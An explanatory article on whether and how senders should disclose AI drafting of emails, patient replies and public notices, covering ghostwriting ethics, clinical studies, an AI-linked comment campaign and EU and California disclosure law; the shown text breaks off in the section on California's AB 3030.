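# Disclosing AI drafting in messages sent under a person's name

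## Who drafts, who checks and who signs

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of the emails, letters and notices that people send under their own names. For example, a clinic's software might draft a reply to a patient's question for a doctor to send, or a manager might type one line into a chatbot and get back three paragraphs for a bereaved colleague. The recipient often sees only a person's name at the bottom. Disclosing AI drafting means telling the recipient, through a notice or some other mark, that software helped write the message.

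Communication researchers study the practice as "AI-mediated communication". *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) applies the term to any exchange between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. This definition covers everything from autocorrect to a letter its signer never saw, so it suits a research agenda but is too broad for deciding what a recipient should know.

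The named sender is the person under whose name a message is sent. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the AI system in its work, such as a hospital, and the provider is the company that makes or supplies the system. Provenance is the record of what drafted a message, who checked it and who answers for it. A label is a visible notice to the recipient that AI was involved. Some providers also build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see.

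Some rules exempt AI-drafted messages from disclosure if a human has reviewed the text. This makes sense when reviewers examine what they approve. But if the exemption encourages people to approve messages without really examining them, recipients aren't told about the AI drafting and don't get the benefit of a human check.

### Degrees of AI involvement

When software only corrects spelling, the named sender has still chosen every sentence. Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher who appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), goes further and uses a chatbot to "clean up" her messages to parents. When a chatbot rewords a message, the facts and purpose remain the sender's, but the tone is only partly theirs. Rewording can also change the meaning, as when "you must return the form" becomes "it would be lovely to have the form back".

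When the sender gives only a short instruction, the model writes most of the message. The sender types something like "tell the team the launch slips to May, sound calm", and the model produces two hundred words, perhaps including reasons and reassurances the sender hadn't thought of. The sender has at least decided to write and chosen the recipient.

Some software drafts a reply before anyone asks for one. Researchers have studied this most closely in patient portals, the secure websites through which patients write to their clinicians. A language model receives the patient's message and material from their record, then drafts a reply. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinician then deletes from the draft, adds to it and sends the result. At a large New York health system, according to NYU Stern, clinicians could press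 "Start with Draft", begin from scratch or use their usual reply screen. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the software there drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never got a response.

In the most automated arrangement, an AI agent, a system that can take actions itself, also sends the message. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, says its billing assistant Penny will eventually complete hospitals' appeals against insurers' refusals to pay "independently within each organization's guardrails". This is a vendor's plan, and the guardrails could still include a human reader.

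Some AI assistants write under their own names rather than a person's. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) presents one of these, Emmie, which answers patients' questions about their records. No doctor's name appears under its answers, so patients have little reason to think a doctor wrote them.

How much AI was involved depends on how the message was written, not on which tool was used. A doctor who discards the records system's draft and types three sentences has written an ordinary reply. A manager who asks a chatbot to reword the same email six times may end up with very little of the original.

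### Four questions behind one signature

Readers have long taken a signature as evidence of who wrote a message, who checked it, who answers for it, and whether the named sender knows about it. Secretaries and speechwriters made that evidence less reliable long before language models by writing words that others signed, and ghostwriting has its own conventions about when this is acceptable. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how emails are laid out, makes some allowance for the practice. When a secretary sends a message for someone else, the secretary's address goes in the Sender field and the author's goes in the From field, but neither field records who checked the text.

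AI drafting separates the four points. The degrees above mostly concern composition, which is the point a sender is most likely to know the truth about.

Checking is harder to establish. A click on "send" shows that somebody approved a message, but not that they read it. Edits are also weak evidence of checking, because a doctor may read a draft carefully and rightly change nothing, or may fix the greeting and miss a wrong dose.

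A sender can be fully responsible for a message that another person or an AI wrote. The AI's deployer may also be responsible, and legal duties vary from place to place. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and concluded that the field still needed practical guidelines for disclosure and accountability.

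Whether the named sender knows about a message is the question people used to have least reason to ask. A secretary who sent a letter for an absent employer could mention it the next morning. When an AI agent sends an email, the named sender may not learn of it until the reply arrives, and until then cannot correct or withdraw it.

### Four example messages

Four invented messages cover most of the ground.

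Message A is a 120-word reply from a clinic to a patient who has asked about a medicine. The records system drafted it unprompted and a doctor approved it. Its length is typical in that AI drafts generally run longer than clinicians' own replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Seegmiller and colleagues counted an average of 55 words in a sample of 300 replies that clinicians had sent in the course of their work. The lengths varied so widely, however, that a patient could not safely infer anything from length alone.

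Message B is a manager's condolence email to an employee whose father has died. The manager gave a chatbot the name and a one-line instruction. The email contains almost no facts that could be wrong, but the employee may care a good deal about whether the manager came up with the wording.

Message C is a public notice about flooding, sent under a city official's name. A press officer had a chatbot draft it from an engineer's notes. Thousands of people may read it, and some will use it to decide whether to leave home, but few will care who worded it.

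Message D is an email in a contract negotiation. An AI agent wrote and sent it, and nobody on the sender's side has read it. The recipient may treat a price in it as an offer.

| Message | Who composed the words | Who checked them | Who answers for them | Does the named sender know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clinic reply | Records system | The doctor, how closely is unclear | Doctor and clinic | Yes |
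| B: condolence email | Chatbot, from one line | The manager, if anyone | Manager | Yes |
| C: flood notice | Chatbot, from an engineer's notes | Press officer, perhaps the official | Official and city | Probably |
| D: contract email | Agent | Nobody | The party the agent acts for, subject to the law | Perhaps not |

A bare "written with AI" label would be a poor summary because it would fit all four messages in the table equally well, even though A and D differ in nearly everything a recipient might want to know.

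### Accuracy and account authentication

Whether AI drafted a message is a separate question from whether the message is accurate. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote in about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The draft was fluent but missed the point, though a tired doctor could have written the same sentence unaided. Hu and colleagues found that AI replies were comparable in quality to those of human experts. A patient who received a message labelled as AI-drafted would know where the wording came from, but not whether the advice about the medicine was right.

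Account authentication is narrower still. The receiving server can check whether an email came from a machine that the domain's owner has authorised or carries a valid cryptographic signature from that domain. A pass shows which domain sent the message, and a login to a patient portal similarly shows which account did. Message C would pass whether the official, a chatbot or an intruder with an employee's password wrote it, and Message D would also pass.

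These checks have even led to the loss of some authorship information that email used to record. Crocker (2021) explains in *Email Author Header Field* that mailing lists began altering the From field so that servers would not reject relayed mail, and that From now serves mainly to identify who handled a message. Crocker proposes an experimental Author field that preserves the original author's address. This would help a reader find the named sender but would not show what drafted the text or who checked it.

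### How common AI drafting is

Surveys give fairly similar figures for how many people write with AI. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) found that by July 2025, 34% of US adults, and about half of those under 30, had used it for writing emails. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 32% of US workers had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions. In Gallup's data for the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI in their role and 51% of those used it for writing and editing, or roughly a quarter of the workforce (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026). Beyond the United States, Reuters Institute's *How people are using generative AI, and what this means for news* (2025) puts weekly use for creating media, a category that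 ranges from poems to emails, at 21% across the countries surveyed.

All of these figures count people, so someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses it for every reply. A count of messages would be more useful. TechRadar's *'Email is at an inflection point'* covers research by the web host Hostinger in which humans wrote only 13% of the world's email, but the other 87% includes all automated messages, such as receipts and password resets, and not just AI drafts sent under a person's name.

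Better estimates exist for public texts like message C, though they are now somewhat old. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) statistically estimated how much of a large body of text came from language models, without classifying individual documents. By late 2024, the estimated share was nearly 14% for United Nations press releases and up to 24% for corporate ones. Growth seemed to have levelled off by then, though according to the paper, newer models may just have become harder to detect.

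The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 19% of US physicians used AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages in early 2026, up from 9% in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a market research survey of executives at 120 US health systems, in which 36% said their system had AI draft replies to patients, up 80% in a year. Message volume creates pressure to use these tools. Clinicians across the BJC and Washington University system in St. Louis receive more than 5 million portal messages a year, according to WashU. At another system, Memorial Hermann, staff have written over 55,000 messages to patients with Epic's drafting tool, by Epic's count.

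Adoption figures overstate how many patients get machine-written sentences, because clinicians who have the tool often don't use its drafts. In the New York system, clinicians chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, NYU Stern reports. In the early pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, usage rates were mostly between 12% and 36%. Use was much heavier at a Dutch university hospital, where Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that clinicians worked from the draft in 58% of replies.

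Clinicians also seem to change much of what they accept. In one pilot in the review by Hu and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. Workers in general seem to edit less. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that, across ten kinds of work task, they kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, though only 6% with no change. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the clinical one appears to include drafts that nobody used and the Epoch survey covered far more than messages. The New York study used the records system's audit logs, where a hospital can look up what its doctors did with message A, whereas Epoch AI had to ask people. When a manager pastes message B from a chatbot into an email, the employer will usually have no record that a draft existed.

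## Deciding whether notice is owed: what human ghostwriting teaches

Human ghostwriting is a good starting point for deciding when a sender owes the recipient notice of AI drafting, because people have had time to work out when they object to ghostwriting that isn't disclosed. A minister can read out a civil servant's speech without being accused of lying, but a professor who signs an article ghostwritten for a drug company risks disgrace.

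### Goffman's three roles

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in 1979 that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words express. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) separates them using the example of a head of state, who is responsible for a statement that a speechwriter composed and a press secretary reads out.

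This is why a ghostwritten speech can be honest. A prime minister who promises to cut fuel duty is lying if the government has no such plan, but not merely because an aide chose the words. Her listeners took her to be making a promise, not claiming to have composed it. That changes if the speaker claims to have written the words. Blum applies Goffman's roles to Melania Trump's 2016 convention speech, parts of which matched an earlier speech by Michelle Obama. Listeners would have accepted Trump's using a speechwriter, but one early defence was that she had written the speech herself. That was false, and a writer later took responsibility.

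Goffman's roles don't include a checker, and a principal can be committed to words they never read. Token review, in which someone approves a draft without really examining it, is older than AI drafting software. *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017) recounts how Warren Harding, campaigning for president in 1920, disagreed with his own speech and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said." It also describes the head of a $50 billion company who addressed business leaders on ethics from a text she hadn't seen, because her speechwriter had finished late. A news report attributed the words solely to her.

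### Norms in different genres

Ernest Bormann, a communication scholar, criticized political speechwriting in 1961, calling ghostwriting "unethical and deceitful" and arguing that audiences take a speech as evidence of the speaker's own ability. For *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024) surveyed 20 speechwriters, some of whom worked for prime ministers. Most rejected Bormann's view, and one called it "ridiculous". Speechwriters have an interest in defending their work, but their reasons are useful. They hold that the speaker owns the speech and must endorse all of it, and they worry about speeches written with too little collaboration or supplied by lobbyists.

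Brandt's *Who's the President?* (2007) traces the demand for ghostwriters to shortages of time, knowledge and skill. The client may gain credit as well as help. Grimm's *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens* (2022) quotes Brandt's later remark that a client "often still gets credit for having put in that time". Audiences know in general that speechwriters exist, but a speaker who thanked one from the podium would probably spoil the effect of the speech.

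Secretaries' letters cause less trouble because the recipient usually wants a decision or a piece of information. Some old business letters ended with "dictated but not read" to warn the recipient that the sender hadn't checked the typed text.

Recommendation letters have no such settled norm. Busy professors sometimes sign a reference that they asked the student to draft. Even if the professor agrees with every sentence, the selection committee receives the candidate's judgement instead of the independent one it wanted. A professor who rewrites the draft and compares the student with others supplies some of that independent judgement.

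Lawyers disagree about hidden drafting. People who represent themselves in court sometimes pay a lawyer to write their papers, then file them under their own names. The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007) permits this without disclosure, replacing a 1978 opinion that required litigants to disclose the help. The association's ethics committee reasoned that the help doesn't affect the merits of the case, and that a lawyer who makes no statement to the court has told it nothing false.

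New York City's bar had taken the opposite view in 1987, according to the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering*. Judges read self-represented people's papers leniently, so a judge who doesn't know a lawyer helped may make allowances the person doesn't need. The American Bar Association answers that good legal drafting is obvious to a reader and bad drafting brings no advantage. In effect, the two sides disagree about whether judges would act differently if they knew about the lawyer.

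Where lawyers must give notice, the required detail varies. A rule quoted in *Ghostwriting Controversy* requires the words "Prepared with the assistance of counsel", which don't identify the lawyer. Colorado requires the lawyer's name, address, telephone number and registration number.

Medical journals condemn ghostwriting outright. In the typical case, a drug company pays a writer to draft an article about its product, and an academic who did little of the work signs it. Under the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, as summarised in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), an author must have contributed significantly to the conception or the data analysis, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for all of it. Approval and responsibility would be enough for a speech, but a medical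 article requires more because doctors may prescribe on the strength of it, and they take the author's name as a sign that someone independent examined the data.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view of ghostwritten evidence in *Kingsland v. Dorsey*, which Grimm discusses. A patent lawyer had lost the right to bring patent cases, partly because ghostwritten trade articles were used to support a patent, and the Court found the practice deceitful. Justice Jackson called ghostwriting "a type of counterfeiting" but dissented, pointing out that lawyers routinely write the affidavits that witnesses swear to.

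### Three conditions for silence

Hidden drafting is generally acceptable when three conditions hold:

1. The audience expects that somebody may have helped.
2. The named sender endorses the content, which means having read it.
3. The recipient is not relying on personal effort or expertise that was absent.

Most political speeches pass the test for going without notice. Harding's failed because he had not endorsed the text. A reference letter drafted by the candidate fails because the committee relies on a judgement that nobody made. Expectation and reliance are connected, since a reader who expects a ghostwriter won't treat fluent prose as proof of the sender's skill.

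Public relations practitioners took much the same view of blogs written for executives. In a survey described by the Institute for Public Relations, they generally accepted undisclosed ghostwriting if the executive supplied the ideas and approved the final text. The institute's article adds that this is ethical only if readers expect it, and nobody had yet established that they do.

### How people credit an AI ghostwriter

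Draxler and colleagues examined what people do when no rule tells them whether to credit AI. In July 2022, 30 participants each posted four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York on a blog-style website. They wrote one themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one GPT-3 text, chose another from three options, and used the third as it was. The upload form had an empty box for the author's name.

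Participants tended to say the AI-written postcards belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author box for any one method. The researchers call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Half the participants used a model trained on their own writing and half only believed they did, but there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

In December 2022, another 96 people each posted two postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited the human. That gap is too small to support a firm conclusion. The rise in the share of participants crediting AI, from under a quarter to about three quarters, is more striking. The menu is the most likely cause because it reminded people that they could credit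 AI, though the experiments also differed in other ways. An organisation that wants staff to disclose AI drafting would do well to offer the choice on the screen where they send messages.

Little was at stake in these experiments because the postcards went to a website rather than a friend, but the participants' reasons also apply to real messages. One thought that not disclosing AI use was fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text", which is the same reasoning as the review exemption. Another wanted to hide the AI's role because recipients would care about it, expecting people to "feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

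### The argument that AI is only another ghostwriter

The case against notice can be set out in steps:

1. Signing words that someone else composed deceives nobody if the audience expects help, the sender endorses the content and the recipient isn't relying on absent effort or expertise.
2. An AI system that drafts a message fills the ghostwriter's role, and the named sender is still the principal.
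3. Everyday AI-drafted messages meet the three conditions about as well as ghostwritten ones do.
4. A sender who deceives nobody owes no notice.
5. Therefore, senders of everyday messages owe no notice of AI drafting.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The premise most open to challenge is that everyday messages meet the conditions.

Readers have had generations to get used to secretaries but only a few years to get used to chatbots. Defenders of non-disclosure can argue that expectations are catching up as AI drafting spreads, but knowing that many people use AI doesn't tell a patient whether their own doctor did. Opinion on labelling is also split. In the first postcard experiment, 17 of the 30 participants opposed mandatory labels on AI-assisted texts and 13 favoured them. In the second, 59 of 96 favoured mandatory labels for AI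 help and 63 favoured them for human help. People who would also label human help don't accept silent ghostwriting of postcards, so the comparison with ghostwriting can't excuse undisclosed AI help there.

AI also makes a long, thoughtful letter a weaker sign of care, because such a letter used to mean that somebody had spent an hour on it. Defenders can reply that people who need help with words may care just as much. Brandt's examples include a writer who helped immigrants with letters to their families. Defenders also sometimes mention greeting cards, whose verses nobody takes for the sender's own, but this is a weaker argument because the recipient can see that the verse is printed.

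A human ghostwriter can also refuse a job. American business speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey named clients they would turn away, such as tobacco executives, and one would quit rather than write a speech meant to harm people. But most of the political speechwriters accepted writing against their convictions as part of the work, and chatbots also refuse some requests. Losing the conversation between writer and speaker seems more serious. A Swedish prime minister's speechwriter described "hours and hours of dialogue" about what the speaker wanted to say, while a one-line instruction to a chatbot involves no such dialogue. The remedy is to read the draft carefully, and notifying the recipient does not replace that.

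AI drafting also differs from ghostwriting in scale. A ghostwriter serves a few clients, whereas one program can write to every legislator in a country. An official can treat ten thousand identical emails as a single campaign, but loses that clue if software words each email differently. Defenders of undisclosed AI drafting reply that campaigns have sent form letters for decades without deceiving anyone, but officials could recognize those as form letters.

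Even an honest sender may owe notice. Some recipients want to know when AI drafted a message so that they can read it more warily. One participant in the postcard experiments favoured labels "to understand if something has been said that doesn't really make sense". The law may also require notice where ghostwriting ethics would not.

The argument succeeds for messages that meet the conditions, but it doesn't justify silence in general.

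### Applying the conditions to messages A and B

The patient in message A, who asked a clinic about a medicine, is relying on the doctor's expertise. If the doctor checked the draft against the record and agreed with it, that expertise went into the message, and it hardly matters that software wrote the sentences. Patients' expectations are a weaker reason to omit notice. Patients know that clinics have staff and templates, but many won't guess that software drafted an answer to their particular question. A short notice would tell them, though it may make them trust the doctor somewhat less.

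If the doctor clicked "send" without checking the advice, the message fails on both endorsement and reliance. A notice that AI helped with the draft would fix neither problem, because the patient would still believe that a doctor had checked the advice. A review exemption therefore suits message A only if the doctor actually reviews it.

Even then, it suits message B badly. The manager can read the condolence email three times and mean every word, but the grieving employee may be relying on the manager having made the effort to write it, which is a different kind of effort from checking a draft.

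A case similar to message B occurred at Vanderbilt University in February 2023. After a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the diversity office at Vanderbilt's Peabody College sent its community a 297-word email about taking care of one another. BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email* quotes a line at the bottom that credited the text as a "paraphrase" from ChatGPT. Two deans and a graduate student had signed the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

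The next day one of the deans apologised for "poor judgment" but said that the office believed in the email's message of inclusivity (Perrotta, 2023, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, in the student newspaper). Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties (Castillo, 2023, *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*).

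The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, asked what exactly there was to apologise for. The office had disclosed its use of AI, though only in small print, and stood by the content. Readers objected to the lack of effort. HuffPost reported that a student whose sister attended Michigan State objected to a computer writing about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". A junior colleague drafting for the deans would probably have caused less offence, because the colleague would have had to do some reflecting.

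This was a single case from ChatGPT's first months, and people may react differently now. Still, a label looks like a poor remedy for message B, because it confirms that the manager didn't make the effort. The manager would do better to write three plain sentences and, at most, have the chatbot correct the spelling.

### Letters and comments in citizens' names

Officials often use letters from the public to judge what people want, so the problem of scale is a practical one. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, ran a field experiment on US state legislators. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3 produced more letters from those examples. The researchers sent over 7,000 legislators 32,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What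 Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that response rates for the machine-written and human-written letters differed by just 2% overall, and didn't differ at all on three of the issues. Legislators' offices evidently did little to separate the two, and GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. A reply doesn't prove, however, that a letter persuaded anyone or that anybody read it closely.

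Unlike the experiment, which was about who composed the letters, a dispute in Southern California is about whether people had agreed to send the comments submitted under their names. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, rejected proposed limits on pollution from heating equipment. The vote was 7–5 and followed more than 20,000 opposing comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a company with an AI-powered advocacy platform, to deliver the comments.

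Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes several odd-looking comments that came from one CiviClick address under different people's names. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written.

Staff contacted 172 of the named people to ask whether they had sent a comment or authorised somebody else to send one. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their comments and three knew nothing about theirs, Government Technology reports. The agency rightly considers this too few replies for a firm conclusion, since nobody can tell how the other 167 would have answered. The campaign's side attributes the volume of comments to outreach to more than half a million people.

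The agency never definitively concluded that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

The agency did better to ask about authorisation than to ask whether AI wrote the text. A resident who read a drafted comment, agreed with it and pressed a button is its principal in Goffman's sense, and the software did the job that campaign staff do with form letters. If the resident never heard of the comment, it is a forgery, and an "AI-assisted" label would only make it look legitimate. The agency is considering human verification for future comments, which will help only if it confirms that the named person agreed to the comment, not just that a human submitted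 it.

Canary Media reports that two county commissioners replied to emails they thought were from constituents. The constituents hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

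## Finding the rule that applies and when human review lifts it

Whether ghostwriting is ethical depends largely on what recipients expect and rely on. Legal duties to disclose AI drafting mostly depend on whether a person or a machine sent the message, whether it went to one reader or to the public, what it was about, and whether somebody checked it first. The law may therefore require a label on a routine public notice but not on a condolence email that hurts its reader.

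Two laws contain clear exemptions for AI text that a human has reviewed: Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, and AB 3030, a California statute on messages to patients, which has applied since 1 January 2025. China also allows AI text to circulate without a visible label, but there the user only has to ask the provider for unlabeled text.

Senders and deployers can find their duty by taking these tests in order:

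1. Did an AI system send the message itself? If so, it must normally identify itself under Article 50(1).
2. If a person sent it, did it go to particular people or to the public? Article 50(4) covers only published text.
3. If it went to the public, was it meant to inform them on a matter of public interest?
4. Does a rule for one sector apply, such as California's rule on clinical information?
5. If any of these rules applies, has someone reviewed the text in the way that rule requires?
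6. Has an AI system changed the text since the review?

The EU tests also apply to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output, and to a deployer outside the EU if it foresees readers there.

Most of the detail on the EU tests comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in every language. By early November it had posted translations on its download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

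### Whether a person or a machine sent the message

Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The provider must design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the interaction. The Commission's reading is that an email exchange can count as such an interaction, even if it consists of one message and one reply, and even if the AI system writes first. A traditional out-of-office reply doesn't count, because the software behind it follows fixed rules and isn't AI as the Act defines it.

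The duty doesn't arise where AI only helps one person communicate with another. The European Commission gives the example of customer service staff who use an AI tool while dealing with the public. A drafting tool in an email program or a patient portal normally falls into the same category, because a person sends the result.

However, a human clicking "send" may not be enough. The Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to get around the duty. Where a service mixes AI-generated replies with human ones, the AI-generated replies need a notice unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". This explicitly requires a human to review and send the replies, and "main interlocutors" suggests that the human must also be conducting the conversation. A support worker who releases chatbot replies in batches of fifty would probably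 not meet that last condition.

The Commission doesn't define "properly reviewed", but it does define human review for published text. A cautious organisation would apply the same standard to its correspondence, though the guidelines don't require this.

The duty also falls on the software supplier, which can't know whether a doctor will review a given draft because it builds the drafting tool before the draft exists. The doctor knows whether she read the draft, but Article 50(1) places no duty on her, or on her clinic unless the clinic is also the tool's provider. If doctors send drafts unread, a regulator relying on Article 50(1) would have to examine the supplier's design, such as whether the software let doctors send drafts without opening them.

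Providers can omit the notice when it is obvious that the other party is AI. The Commission would confine this exception to cases that leave an average member of the audience with "almost no doubt". It adds that people's general awareness of chatbots doesn't mean they recognise one when they encounter it. On this reading, providers can't argue, at least under Article 50(1), that AI is now so common that recipients should assume it.

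### Agents that write on someone's behalf

The guidelines are stricter for agents than for drafting tools. An agent that manages correspondence or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is AI and who it is acting for. The Commission argues that people need to know where a message came from, who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences.

The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose AI. According to the Commission's summary, Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could decide that the Act doesn't require naming the person. But the name is often more useful to the recipient, because an agent's offer is worth little until the recipient knows whom it might bind.

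Providers often can't predict whom an AI agent will write to. When they can't, the European Commission wants the agent to identify itself wherever a person is reasonably likely to read the message, including someone representing a company. Messages between two agents are exempt if they aren't intended to reach a person. The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email as an example of adequate notice, but a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough.

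Agents should also identify themselves to the people who instruct them, at steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. This could help a named sender who would otherwise learn about an email only when the recipient replies. It doesn't entitle the sender to see each message before it goes out.

### Whether the text counts as published

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It also covers deepfakes, under different conditions.

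Text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. The European Commission lists "private, interpersonal correspondence (for professional purposes)" and texts that circulate inside an organisation as unpublished. A consultant who uses AI to edit advice for a client therefore doesn't have to label it under this provision, even if the client acts on it.

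Whether anyone can read a message seems to matter more than how many people receive it. A company can send an AI-written announcement to 10,000 employees without publishing it, while a small town's web page is open to anyone. A European university that sent an email like Vanderbilt's about the Michigan State shooting could probably treat it as an internal communication, in which case Article 50(4) would not require a label.

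The other two parts of the test exclude fewer texts. To inform the public, a text must communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, which leaves out very short texts with no real content. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, security, consumer safety and the environment, at local as well as national level. A weather service's AI-generated storm warning on social media qualifies, but novels do not, nor does advertising that makes no claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability.

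The deployer is the organisation, not the employee who typed the prompt. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty under Article 50(4). AI-written text that an organisation publishes from 2 August 2026 needs a label even if the AI wrote it earlier, but text published before that date does not.

### What counts as review under Article 50(4)

A deployer can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

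Human review means "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It must at least include checking the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.

The European Commission also lists what doesn't qualify:

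- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy, without applying it to the text
- having another AI system do the review
- giving cursory approval without engaging with the substance

This list describes token review fairly precisely and excludes it. A deployer can't avoid disclosure for an unread article by pointing to the editor's name on the website, or by running the article through a second model and correcting a few commas.

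The standard requires a competent reviewer as well as a deliberate review. Someone who knows nothing about water treatment may carefully examine every line of a notice on drinking water and still not be competent to say whether the advice is right. The Commission doesn't require a licence or job title, so deployers have to decide what knowledge is relevant and be able to defend the choice.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. The public should be able to find out who holds it and how to contact them, for example in a website's legal notice. Readers of an exempt text can then identify whom to hold to account, even if they aren't told that AI was used.

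Using AI to change a text after an editor has approved it can void the exemption. If somebody uses AI to modify, add to or reformulate the text, the deployer must treat the result as AI-generated again. The Commission's wording leaves some doubt about small changes, because it refers to any reformulation in one sentence and to "substantive" intervention in the next. An automatic spelling correction presumably doesn't affect the exemption, but asking AI to "make this shorter and friendlier" is not safe, since the shorter version can lose a condition or a warning. The simplest way to comply is to make human review the last step before publication.

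### What the Code of Practice requires

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns these conditions into a procedure. The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Organisations that sign it can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance.

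Under Commitment 4 of the section for deployers, media companies already subject to editorial standards can use their existing review procedures. Other signatories must have a policy, proportionate to their size, for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the organisational measures and staff that ensure adequate review. Signatories must also publish contact details for the responsible person or function.

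Bontcheva and colleagues state expressly that individual reviews don't have to be documented, and they make any record of the type of review or of AI's involvement optional. A city could therefore comply with Commitment 4 by keeping a policy that names its communications director and says that two trained officers check every notice. The city might then have no record of whether either officer had checked a particular notice.

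One argument for this leniency is that a local newspaper or a small charity could spend more time logging reviews than doing them. Another is that a log can record a review that was only a formality. The code also obliges signatories to investigate well-supported reports of missing labels, but an outsider will find it hard to support a report when neither the text nor any required record shows how the text was written and reviewed.

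Organisations that don't sign the code must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission expects them to compare their measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information from the authorities. They therefore have some reason to keep the individual records that signatories can do without.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but a recipient who doesn't suspect AI was involved is unlikely to.

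### California's rule for messages to patients

Unlike Article 50(4), the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers private messages. It applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices when they use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status.

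AB 3030 doesn't cover scheduling, billing or other clerical matters. It therefore doesn't require a clinic to include a notice in a billing letter, even if software wrote and sent the letter and no human read it.

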